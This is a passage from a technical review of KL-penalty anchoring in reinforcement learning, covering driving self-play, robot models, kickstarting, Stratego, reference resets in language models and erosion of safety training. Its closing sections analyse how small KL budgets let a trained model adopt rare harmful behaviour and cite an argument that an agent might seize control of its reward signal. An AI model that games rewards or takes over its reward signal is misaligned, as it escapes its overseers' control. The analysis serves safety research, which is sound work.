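Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference to them. For comparison, SMART, a leading imitation method, had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5% when trained on 30 minutes of driving and 1.6% when trained on all 52 days in the dataset.

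The 10-minute anchor lowered the overall score and was worse than no anchor on most measures. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so collisions caused by others rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Part of the increase in total collisions could be chance, since the reported margins of error on the two totals are 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points. The replayed cars also can't brake or swerve, so a policy that drives at an unexpected speed may get hit from behind.

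Every anchor also made the policy leave the road more often. With 30 minutes of data, the score was practically the same as without an anchor, because more departures from the road offset the reduction in collisions. The anchor did change how the policy drove. Without an anchor, cars raced to their destinations in an average of 3.8 seconds, because discounting makes an early reward worth more. Anchored cars took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections. Their average distance ahead of or behind the recorded human driver was 5.6 meters, down from 13.3 without an anchor.

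Crashes also became much milder. Without an anchor, about 50 at-fault crashes in 10,000 scenes changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. With an anchor, about one did.

The trained policies drove far better than the clones that anchored them. The order of the KL may help explain this. A reference-first penalty increases little when the policy occasionally makes a maneuver that the clone never makes, so the reward can teach the policy to avoid crashes the clone would have had. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't yet understand how this correction happens or how much it depends on the anchor's quality.

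The anchor doesn't make up for a lack of varied training scenes. With 10 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was about 14% with or without the 30-minute anchor. With the anchor, it fell to 0.7% only when there were 50,000 scenes. On the 200 new scenes with the most crossing paths, the rate was 4.9% without an anchor and 2.6% with the 30-minute anchor, barely better than SMART's 2.7%. The advantage over imitation therefore nearly disappears where coordination is hardest. Replayed drivers are also a limited stand-in for people because they don't react to the car.

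### Larger references, and no human reference at all

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to CAT-K, a much larger imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. It used a policy-first penalty and 1 billion training steps. CAT-K sees the whole scene, while each driving policy sees only what is within 50 meters. This reverses the arrangement in which the default policy sees less than the agent. A driving policy can't match CAT-K's reaction to something outside its own view, so some divergence is unavoidable however well the policy learns.

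The main measure was a realism score that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, self-play with a penalty toward a small clone scored 0.716, and self-play anchored to CAT-K scored 0.741. CAT-K itself scored 0.766, but its network was about 50 times larger and it simulated traffic about a tenth as fast.

Cornelisse and colleagues got a bigger improvement from a small clone. Using 30 minutes of human data, they raised their realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, though they trained for 20 times as many steps in a different simulator. More human data did not raise the score further. A better reference policy may help, but these results don't show that small clones are useless.

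Chang and colleagues also tested a reward for taking actions that the reference considers likely. The difference between this and the KL penalty is clear from splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π || π₀) = E[ log π₀(a) ] + entropy of π

The likelihood reward is only the first part of the KL penalty. It is highest when the policy always takes the reference's most likely action, even where people choose several. When added to a reward for reaching the goal, the likelihood reward gave a realism score of 0.69, while the KL penalty gave 0.73. The likelihood reward also made behavior less varied. With the KL penalty, the goal reward was no longer needed, since a policy trained with only that penalty and deductions for collisions and leaving the road scored 0.74.

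Even a poor reference model could be useful. A small one scored only 0.64 when it controlled traffic itself, but a policy anchored to it scored 0.73. The likely reason is that an imitation model's small errors accumulate as it drives into unfamiliar situations, but its predictions of the next action can still be good, and the policy learns from reward how to recover from mistakes.

A detailed reward can take the place of a human reference. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play with reward terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort, among others. The weights on these terms varied at random between cars, which produced both cautious and aggressive drivers. They distilled the policy into one that drives from camera images. In a photorealistic simulator, this policy had a driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7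 and 38.1 for two versions of the same planner trained on human trajectories. The score measures how well a car drives, but it is little evidence of whether the car drives like a person.

### When a clone is falsely certain

During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty also applies in situations the demonstrators never reached. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues show how this can ruin training when actions are continuous and the cloned policy is Gaussian.

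Suppose the agent's action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone's has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The policy-first divergence is

KL(π || π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

The gradient with respect to the agent's mean is

(μ − μ₀) / σ₀²

The clone's variance is in the denominator, so the gradient grows without limit as the clone becomes more certain. If the means differ by 0.1, the gradient is 10 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 1,000 when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty then outweighs the reward, and the agent copies the clone whether or not the clone's action makes sense.

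Ideally, a clone would become less certain away from its demonstrations, but neural networks trained by maximum likelihood became more certain. This training fits a network to the demonstrated actions and does not directly constrain its uncertainty elsewhere. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, the clone's variance was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them. The variance kept shrinking as training continued.

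To test whether the variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 made the KL penalty and the gradients explode, and learning slowed or failed. Even smaller values caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the gradient but doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the agent toward bad actions in unfamiliar situations as strongly as toward good actions in familiar ones. The neural-network clones in these experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. Rewarding the clone for higher entropy and averaging several clones also didn't fully prevent the collapse.

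The remedy in the paper is a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that keeps all the demonstrations and compares each new situation with them. A function k measures how similar two situations are. If S is the set of demonstrated situations, the variance in a new situation s is

σ₀²(s) = k(s,s) − k(s,S) k(S,S)⁻¹ k(S,s)

With a single noiseless demonstration and k(s,s) = 1, the variance is 1 minus the squared similarity. A similarity of 0.99 gives a variance of 0.02, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. The penalty is therefore strong near the demonstrations and weak far from them, where the agent can explore.

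On the door task, the agent succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but at most 20% of the time with references that had the same mean actions and took their variance from neural networks. On a simulated running task, the method learned as well from one demonstration as from 15. It trained more slowly, however, taking 47 seconds per round instead of 12 when there were 15,000 demonstrated steps.

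The problem comes from cloning a small set of recordings with a network whose output doesn't show when a state lies outside them. It isn't specific to human data, since the demonstrations for the running task came from a trained agent.

The driving anchor trained on the least data, the 10-minute clone, also seems to have been overconfident. Its loss on new human driving was 15.7, compared with 5.3 for the 30-minute clone and 1.3 for the 30-hour clone. In nats, a loss of 15.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six million for what the driver did. Training still remained stable. With discrete actions and a reference-first penalty, the gradient for each action's score is π(a) − π₀(a), which always lies between −1 and 1, so a badly wrong anchor can't make it explode, though it can still pull the policy toward bad actions.

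Reference-first KL also has problems in unfamiliar situations. *VLA-OPD* (2026) trained robot policies to match a teacher in the situations the policies themselves reached. Reference-first KL produced extreme entropy, while policy-first KL gave more stable updates and higher success rates.

### Reward training for robot models

OpenVLA, the robot model from the previous section, is a vision-language-action model. Developers usually train such models on demonstrations, and many now add reinforcement learning. *VLA-RL* (2025), for example, applied it to OpenVLA, which then outperformed the strongest fine-tuned baseline by 4.5% on 40 manipulation tasks.

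There is no standard practice for penalizing divergence from the imitation policy. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO, which limits the size of each update, without such a penalty. *VLAW* (2026) derives its update from the usual objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, and applies it to real robot tasks with frequent contact and soft objects.

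*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty. The agent started as a version of OpenVLA trained on a few demonstrations. The reference was a separate copy trained on 2,000 demonstrations generated by motion-planning software, so the agent, unlike a typical language model, did not start at its reference. The penalty was reference-first, and its coefficient was 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then fell steadily to zero by step 300,000.

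| Training | Steps of reinforcement learning | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the reference) | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the reference | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with an added imitation loss on the demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with the fading KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
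| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

The penalty roughly halved the training needed to reach the same performance. The agent that started from the reference's weights did worse than the one that started from other weights and was penalized for diverging from the reference, particularly when the unfamiliar settings required different movements. In those settings, the first agent succeeded 51% of the time and the penalized agent 79%. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the part of the network they trained had fitted the demonstrations so closely that training on reward alone could not easily change it.

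A weak penalty did worse than none. With an initial coefficient of 0.1, success was 68% in familiar settings and 52% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 75% and 64% for plain PPO. With a coefficient of 0.3, the figures were 82% and 63%. There is no obvious reason a slight pull toward a competent policy would be harmful, and with only one or two training runs per setting, the result may be noise. The highest coefficient tested was the best, so the most effective value could be higher. Keeping the coefficient at 0.6 throughout gave 86% and 75%, somewhat worse than letting it decay.

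*MAGNIFIED* (2026) tested the penalty on a multimodal language model that plans a car's route. Removing the penalty made the plans worse and less like those of human drivers, though the results suggest that too strong a penalty can limit performance.

In the robot experiment, plain PPO eventually caught up, whereas the Minecraft agent without a penalty stayed stuck. One plausible reason is that the Minecraft agent had to retain a skill for much longer before being rewarded for it. Each robot episode lasted 80 steps and the reward tracked progress on the task, so useful movements were rewarded quickly. A Minecraft episode lasted 12,000 steps, and the agent had to learn several other skills before it could get any reward for smelting.

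## Anchoring later training to policies learned by reinforcement

An agent already trained on reward can also serve as the reference for a new agent. Because the new agent is meant to surpass the old one, researchers usually phase out the KL penalty during training or replace the reference with a newer one. While the penalty lasts, how much it helps depends heavily on whether the old agent trained in the situations the new one meets first.

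### Kickstarting

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a "student" with help from a finished "teacher". The student acts in the environment and learns from its rewards as usual. At every state it reaches, the teacher network computes its own action probabilities, and the student's loss includes a penalty for giving low probability to the actions the teacher favors:

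loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β H(teacher || student)

H(teacher || student) = −Σ π_teacher(a) log π_student(a)

This cross-entropy equals KL(teacher || student) plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so kickstarting uses a reference-first penalty. The penalty applies to the student's choice in the current state and does not reduce the reward. Unlike in Distral, the student therefore has no incentive to avoid states where it will disagree with the teacher.

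The coefficient β falls toward zero during training. Schmitt and colleagues mostly used population-based training to set the schedule. In this method, several agents learn in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the weights and settings of the better ones, with small random changes. They tested their approach on the DMLab-30 tasks with a small teacher network and a much larger student. A score of 100 on DMLab-30 means human-level performance on all 30 tasks.

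| Coefficient β | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher itself | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network, no teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

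With a constant coefficient, the student learned quickly and then stalled just above its teacher's final score, more than ten points below what the same network reached without a teacher. A reward-trained reference can therefore hold an agent back while the penalty stays on. The experiment had no imitation prior, so it doesn't show whether a cloned teacher of the same quality would have held the student back as much.

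The best schedule removed the penalty after 2 billion frames, but at 10 billion the student was still nine points ahead of the network trained without a teacher. The ranking of the schedules is less reliable, because small changes in timing moved the final score by up to nine points in no consistent direction.

A student can also have a different teacher for each task. With 30 specialists as teachers, the large network reached 73.8, and it needed about a tenth of the usual training to reach 50. Training only on the teachers' probabilities, without rewards, gave clearly worse results. One specialist never learned to play its laser-tag level because the level had a single opponent, whom it rarely met. Population-based training soon cut that teacher's coefficient to nearly zero, and the student learned the level anyway, using skills from a similar level with three opponents. A fixed penalty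 would have kept pulling the student toward the failed specialist's bad play.

### Replacing the teacher

A student trained with a teacher's help can become the teacher of the next agent. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes five generations of agents trained this way in XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world with a vast number of possible games. Each generation was a population of agents, and those after the first learned partly by distillation from the best agent of the previous generation.

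The first two generations earned reward by achieving a goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again, which encouraged them to explore what they could change. The resulting agent got some reward on 91% of test tasks but played many of them badly. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward and quickly overtook that agent. From the second generation to the fifth, the score at the 10th percentile of tasks rose from 23% to 82% of a reference level based on other agents' best results.

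In an experiment modeled on the third generation, the distillation loss lasted for the first 4 billion of 20 billion steps. After that, nothing penalized an agent for dropping its teacher's habits, and no later generation was penalized for diverging from the first teacher. That was useful here, because the habit of undoing a goal is harmful once the ordinary reward applies. But a habit the designers wanted to keep would have had no more protection, unless it also earned reward.

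The researchers also kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth did better even after the same amount of training, so starting again with a teacher had some advantage over continuing. DeepMind used the same technique in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), where a teacher with 23 million parameters guided an agent with 265 million, again for the first 4 billion steps.

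### A reference that follows the agent in Stratego

DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego, keeps its penalty at full strength but repeatedly replaces the reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted it to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Each Stratego player hides the identity of 40 pieces, so good play has to be partly random. In such games, ordinary self-play tends to cycle as each side adapts to the other's latest strategy.

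The remedy subtracts from each player's reward β times the log ratio between its policy and the reference, and adds the same quantity computed for its opponent, which keeps the game zero-sum. With the reference fixed, learning converges to a single pair of policies. That pair becomes the next reference, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The example uses β = 0.2 and starts from a reference that nearly always chooses heads. The first round below is from their paper, and the next two come from solving the same equations again.

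| Stage | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

If the reference had stayed fixed, the first player would have kept choosing heads 89.6% of the time, and an opponent who always chose tails would have beaten it at that rate. Replacing the reference removes this weakness, along with nearly all of the original preference for heads, even though β stays the same. A constant coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a lasting constraint unless the reference is constant too.

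In Stratego, DeepNash started from scratch and went through roughly 160 reference policies over 7.2 million learning steps, blending each into the next to avoid sudden changes. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the all-time ranking.

Later work on games with hidden information still uses the penalty mainly to stabilize learning. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which uses strong regularization and large updates early in self-play, then weaker regularization and smaller updates. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters as the reference. This average combines strategies from different points in the cycle, so it may retain useful options slightly longer than the latest policy would.

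### Penalties on visited states and on stored states

The most direct evidence on fixed references of both kinds comes from Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. Their agents start as copies of the prior, as language models do. The paper divides the states of a task into "close" ones, which the agent meets from the beginning, and "far" ones, which it can reach only after learning to handle the close ones. The agent can lose its skill in far states while it practices on close ones, and this happens in two situations:

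- In a state coverage gap, the prior is good in far states but never learned what to do in close ones.
- In an imperfect-cloning gap, the prior is a slightly flawed copy of a good policy. Its small errors add up, so the agent rarely gets to the far states, and it forgets them while correcting its behavior in the close ones.

One study compared two penalties based on KL(prior || policy). Kickstarting applies the penalty in states the agent is currently visiting. The other, called behavioral cloning in the study, applies it in a stored set of states from the prior's own training.

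One of their toy problems shows why it matters which states the penalty covers. An agent on a line has to walk right to fetch an apple and then carry it back to the left. The prior learned only the return trip, and it may have learned to go left whatever it observes. Suppose it also goes left 99% of the time on the way out. A policy that goes right 99% of the time there diverges from it by 4.5 nats per step, or 135 nats over 30 steps, and kickstarting penalizes all of it. A penalty on stored states from the return trip doesn't constrain the agent on the way out, but still helps preserve its behavior on the way back.

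In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, the prior was an imitation prior, cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a bot with hand-written rules. The clone scored about 5,200 but rarely left the first level, which is a case of the imperfect-cloning gap.

| Training in NetHack | Final score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| From the clone, no penalty | 647 | 1.02 |
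| From the clone, penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| From the clone, penalty on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| From the clone, penalty on visited states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without a penalty, the agent lost almost everything it had learned by imitation and ended up scoring below an agent trained from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the clone's score. The two KL penalties are harder to compare, because the coefficient for visited states started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the one for stored states stayed at 2. Some of kickstarting's lead may come from this decay.

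Kickstarting had a weakness in NetHack. A side branch of the dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate reward but lead to valuable equipment. The agent rarely got that far early in training, so the penalty on visited states did not preserve the skill well, much as in the Minecraft furnace example. The penalty on stored states kept training the agent on it throughout.

The priors in the other two environments had learned from reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms and very few rewards, the prior had trained from the seventh room onward, but the new agent had to start from the first. In the other environment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The prior had mastered only the last two stages.

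Wołczyk and colleagues say that kickstarting failed completely in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot arm task, but they do not report its scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the penalty on stored states kept the agent's success rate in the seventh room close to the prior's, and the agent learned faster and scored higher than it did without a penalty. With the penalty on stored states, the robot arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, while plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. Storing only 100 states preserved most of the benefit on the robot task, though performance on the old stages dipped further at the start.

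### Origin or coverage

Kickstarting therefore worked with the imitation prior and failed with both reward-trained ones. But the NetHack clone had also learned from whole games, including the opening, while the reward-trained priors had never practiced the beginning of their tasks. Because of this second difference, the experiments don't establish that reward-trained priors make poor anchors.

Wołczyk and colleagues attribute the failures to kickstarting pulling the agent toward the prior's outputs in states where the prior had never trained. The problem is especially clear in the robot's network, which has a separate output layer for each stage. The layers for hammering and pushing presumably still held their arbitrary starting values, so the agent was penalized for departing from noise.

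Another of their robot experiments used a prior from the same source but changed when the agent needed its skills, putting the two familiar stages first and the two new ones last. Plain fine-tuning then did about as well as the methods designed to prevent forgetting, and sometimes slightly better. The agent had lost the skills because it had to spend a long time learning something else before it could use them, not because training on reward had made them inherently fragile.

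Results from other studies fill in the combinations that this one lacks.

| Kind of prior | Prior had trained in the states the agent visits | Prior had not trained there |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | NetHack clone: kickstarting doubled the score | Clones of a simulated hand opening a door: at most 20% success |
| Reinforcement | DMLab-30 teachers: faster learning and higher final scores | *Montezuma's Revenge* and robot arm: kickstarting failed |

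The door-opening result comes from Rudner and colleagues' overconfident cloned policies. In the table, the penalty helps when the prior covers the relevant states and fails when it doesn't, regardless of how the prior was trained. The tasks, algorithms and starting weights all differ, so this evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would clone the robot prior from recordings of its own last two stages and use the clone for kickstarting. If coverage explains the pattern, kickstarting with the clone should also fail.

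A prior's origin can still indirectly affect which states it covers. An agent trained on reward mostly sees the states its own policy leads to, and once it is good at a task, it may stop seeing the mistakes it used to make. Human recordings also have gaps, but in different places. In these experiments, however, the researchers created the gap by choosing where the prior's training began.

### Resetting the reference in language models

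A language model's reference may also have been trained with reinforcement learning, or on the outputs of a model that was. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the RL-trained DeepSeek-R1, so the first reference is an RL prior. It trains the model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following, and several times replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model.

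They give two reasons for this design. They say the argument for dropping the KL penalty altogether applies mostly to base models that can't yet reason at length, while a model that already reasons well benefits from a penalty that keeps training stable and its outputs varied. But as training continues, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and leave the model little room to improve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) credits reference resets to ProRL, a 2025 method, and adds that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

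The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, but the loss used the K3 estimator, which probably made the penalty effective, as in Liao and colleagues' training on videos of rooms.

The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and scores dropped. The second run used the same setup with a new reference, and scores rose again. This is the report's cleanest evidence that resetting the reference helps, because later runs also changed the data, the rewards or the number of responses per problem. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, which could have helped by itself. Over the whole process, scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

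With a policy-first penalty, the changes add up across resets just as they do in a trust region. If every round reaches its optimum, then after n rounds with the same rewards

πₙ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( n r(a)/β )

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty toward the original reference with coefficient β/n. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore let the policy move as far from that reference as a single fixed penalty at β = 0.01.

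The path to that optimum also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/n in round n. Both methods have the same ideal solution in every round. The schedule beat a constant β, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round, which a weak penalty toward a distant reference can't do.

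In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed reference can also slow learning drastically. They define response coverage as how often a model produces one of the best responses to a prompt. In their example, the base model does so at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training can make the probability of a best response exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising.

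Each update is larger for responses the model already gives often, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a rarer and better one. The policy then takes a very long time to recover. A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak if the policy is to end up near the best achievable reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the better response has been crowded out. Resetting the anchor between rounds allows a strong penalty in every round and still lets the policy move far from the base model overall.

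The proof uses exact gradients and a deliberately constructed problem, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also assumes that the reward is the goal. If developers want the reference policy to protect something the reward leaves out, the problem is letting the trained policy move far from it.

### Specialists distilled into one model

By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist model for each skill and then distilling them all into one model. In this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that a specialist, chosen for each prompt, assigns on those responses.

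*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists for skills including mathematics, coding, search, safety and knowing when to abstain. Training the student on text the specialists wrote would not teach it how to handle situations caused by its own mistakes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two experts, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) has seven specialists and a student that starts from a general supervised model.

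The structure resembles Distral's, with several task policies and one shared policy, but the influence runs differently.

| | Distral | Distillation from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Task policies | Learn alongside the shared policy | Finish first, then stay frozen |
| Direction of influence | Both ways | From specialists to student |
| What the shared policy sees | Everything except the task | The full prompt |
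| Whose experience it learns from | The task policies' | Its own |
| Divergence it minimizes | KL(task policy \|\| default) | KL(student \|\| specialist), in Beam |
| Main product | Better task policies | The shared policy itself |

In Distral, the pull toward the default also keeps the task policies from drifting too far apart. Specialists have no such link to each other, but they often start from the same checkpoint, which matters when a student learns from them. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) branches its specialists from the student's own checkpoint and measures how much the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens overlap on text the student wrote. When the overlap is small, the student has more trouble learning from the teacher. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) first merges the specialists' weights, which gives the student a better starting point.

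Low overlap may partly be another coverage problem. The student can write passages that the specialist would never have written, and the specialist's probabilities are less reliable there.

*Motif 3* uses neither task rewards nor a penalty for diverging from the original model during distillation, so the student is trained only to match the specialists. By contrast, in kickstarting with several teachers, the student continued to receive rewards, which let it surpass its teachers.

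If developers later use the finished model as a reference, it is an uneven RL prior, because its probabilities on each type of prompt come mostly from one specialist. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, each specialist performed best in its own domain and worse than the others elsewhere. A dangerous request phrased as a coding problem might therefore be assigned to a coding specialist whose training did little to preserve refusals. A later KL penalty would preserve whatever that specialist taught, so the assignment of prompts to teachers partly determines which safety behaviors the reference contains.

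### How safety training fades in later fine-tuning

Models trained with reinforcement learning can quickly lose what they learned if later training doesn't penalize departures from the learned policy. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make four Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and a Mistral model safer. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, using a range of learning rates and training lengths.

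Rewards for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models diverged from their safety-trained versions. At around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response, helpfulness came close to collapsing in every model. Larger models kept more of both rewards at the same divergence.

These curves come close to measuring anchoring strength, since they plot the behavior to be preserved against divergence. But they include neither a comparison at equal gains in mathematics nor models that learned the same safe behavior by imitation. Without the imitation-trained models, the results can't show that reward-trained safety is unusually fragile. The type of later training probably matters too, since *RL's Razor* found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

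Sabbaghi and colleagues propose making the first round of training more robust, since whoever fine-tunes a model later may not use a penalty. Their method maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL divergence of the model could have. This leads to the objective

−λ log E[ exp( −r/λ ) ]

in which a smaller λ gives more weight to the worst responses. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are equal, but at λ = 0.5 the steady model scores 0.9 and the erratic one about 0.75. The erratic model already produces bad responses, so later training can make them common with only a small divergence.

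In experiments, this method preserved safety better than standard training after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When models trained on mathematics went on to learn coding, those trained with the robust objective also kept 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than those trained with GRPO. All of these models had trained on reward, so the training objective can change how well a behavior survives even when the kind of prior stays the same.

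## How much departure a fixed penalty permits

Later training can make a rare behavior routine with only a modest KL divergence from the reference policy, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity. If the reference gives a response one time in a million, a policy that gives it every time has a divergence of 13.8 nats. A limit of 20 nats is enough to adopt a behavior that the reference would show about once in 500 million episodes.

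### The price of one behavior from a mixture

The ideal default policy for several tasks is a mixture that, as Tirumala and colleagues explain, acts as if it had picked one task at random and run that task's policy. Suppose it picks behavior b with probability p. Write P_b(τ) for the probability of a whole episode τ under that behavior and P₀(τ) for its probability under the mixture. The other behaviors can only add to an episode's probability, so

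P₀(τ) ≥ p P_b(τ)

The ratio of P_b(τ) to P₀(τ) is therefore at most 1/p for every episode, and averaging its logarithm gives

KL(P_b || P₀) ≤ log(1/p)

The environment's randomness affects both policies equally, so it cancels from the ratio and leaves the sum of the divergences at each step. The bound therefore applies to the undiscounted KL divergence over a whole episode of any length. With eight equally likely tasks, a policy that commits to one of them diverges from the prior by at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, over the episode.

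This bound assumes that the reference conditions on the history. Suppose the reference is a mixture of "always left" and "always right" with equal probability, and the policy turns left 100 times. If the reference conditions on earlier turns, only the first turn adds to the KL divergence, as in the earlier example of three junctions, so the total is 0.69 nats. Without the history, each turn adds 0.69 nats, and the total is 69 nats.

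The difference matters because reward can keep accumulating after a one-time penalty. Suppose an episode has 100 turns, each left turn earns 0.1, and β = 1. With the memoryless reference, the optimal policy turns left only 52% of the time. With the other reference, it turns left throughout 99.995% of episodes, because the return of 10 outweighs the penalty of 0.69.

A reference language model conditions on all the preceding text, including what the trained model has already written. If the trained model switches to a different behavior in the first sentence, the reference can then predict that behavior too, so continuing it adds almost no KL divergence. A low average KL per token can therefore be misleading, because all of the divergence could have come from that initial switch.

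A policy also doesn't have to adopt a behavior every time. Raising an event's probability from p to q costs at least

q log( q/p ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

| Probability under the reference | Nats to reach 1% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

If a harm would be unacceptable even 1% of the time, almost any practical KL budget is too loose to protect against it by itself.

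### Simple behaviors that an imitator can't rule out

A mixture can contain behaviors that nobody demonstrated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a careful imitator of human behavior cannot avoid this. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has too little evidence to know what a person would do, so it must give some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent trained on reward can then seek out those actions.

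Their formal argument uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler ones start with more weight. The imitator observes trusted people acting and updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

According to the theorem, once something happens for the first time, any reward level below the maximum can be exceeded by a policy that stays within a certain KL divergence of the imitator for the rest of the period considered. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the new event and a number that encodes the target reward level. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent runs, and it depends only indirectly, if at all, on how much human data the imitator has seen.

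The proof is a version of the mixture bound. For every hypothesis about the people, there is another that makes the same predictions until the new event and predicts reward-seeking behavior afterward. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Earlier data don't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to seeking reward while adding at most Δ log 2 nats to the KL divergence, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

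More human data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, as it could be if the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a policy. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and real language models resemble it only loosely. The bound also grows with the length of the switch, from 21 nats for 30 bits to 693 nats for 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes of code. With a bound of 693 nats, the theorem does not show that a 20-nat budget would permit the switch.

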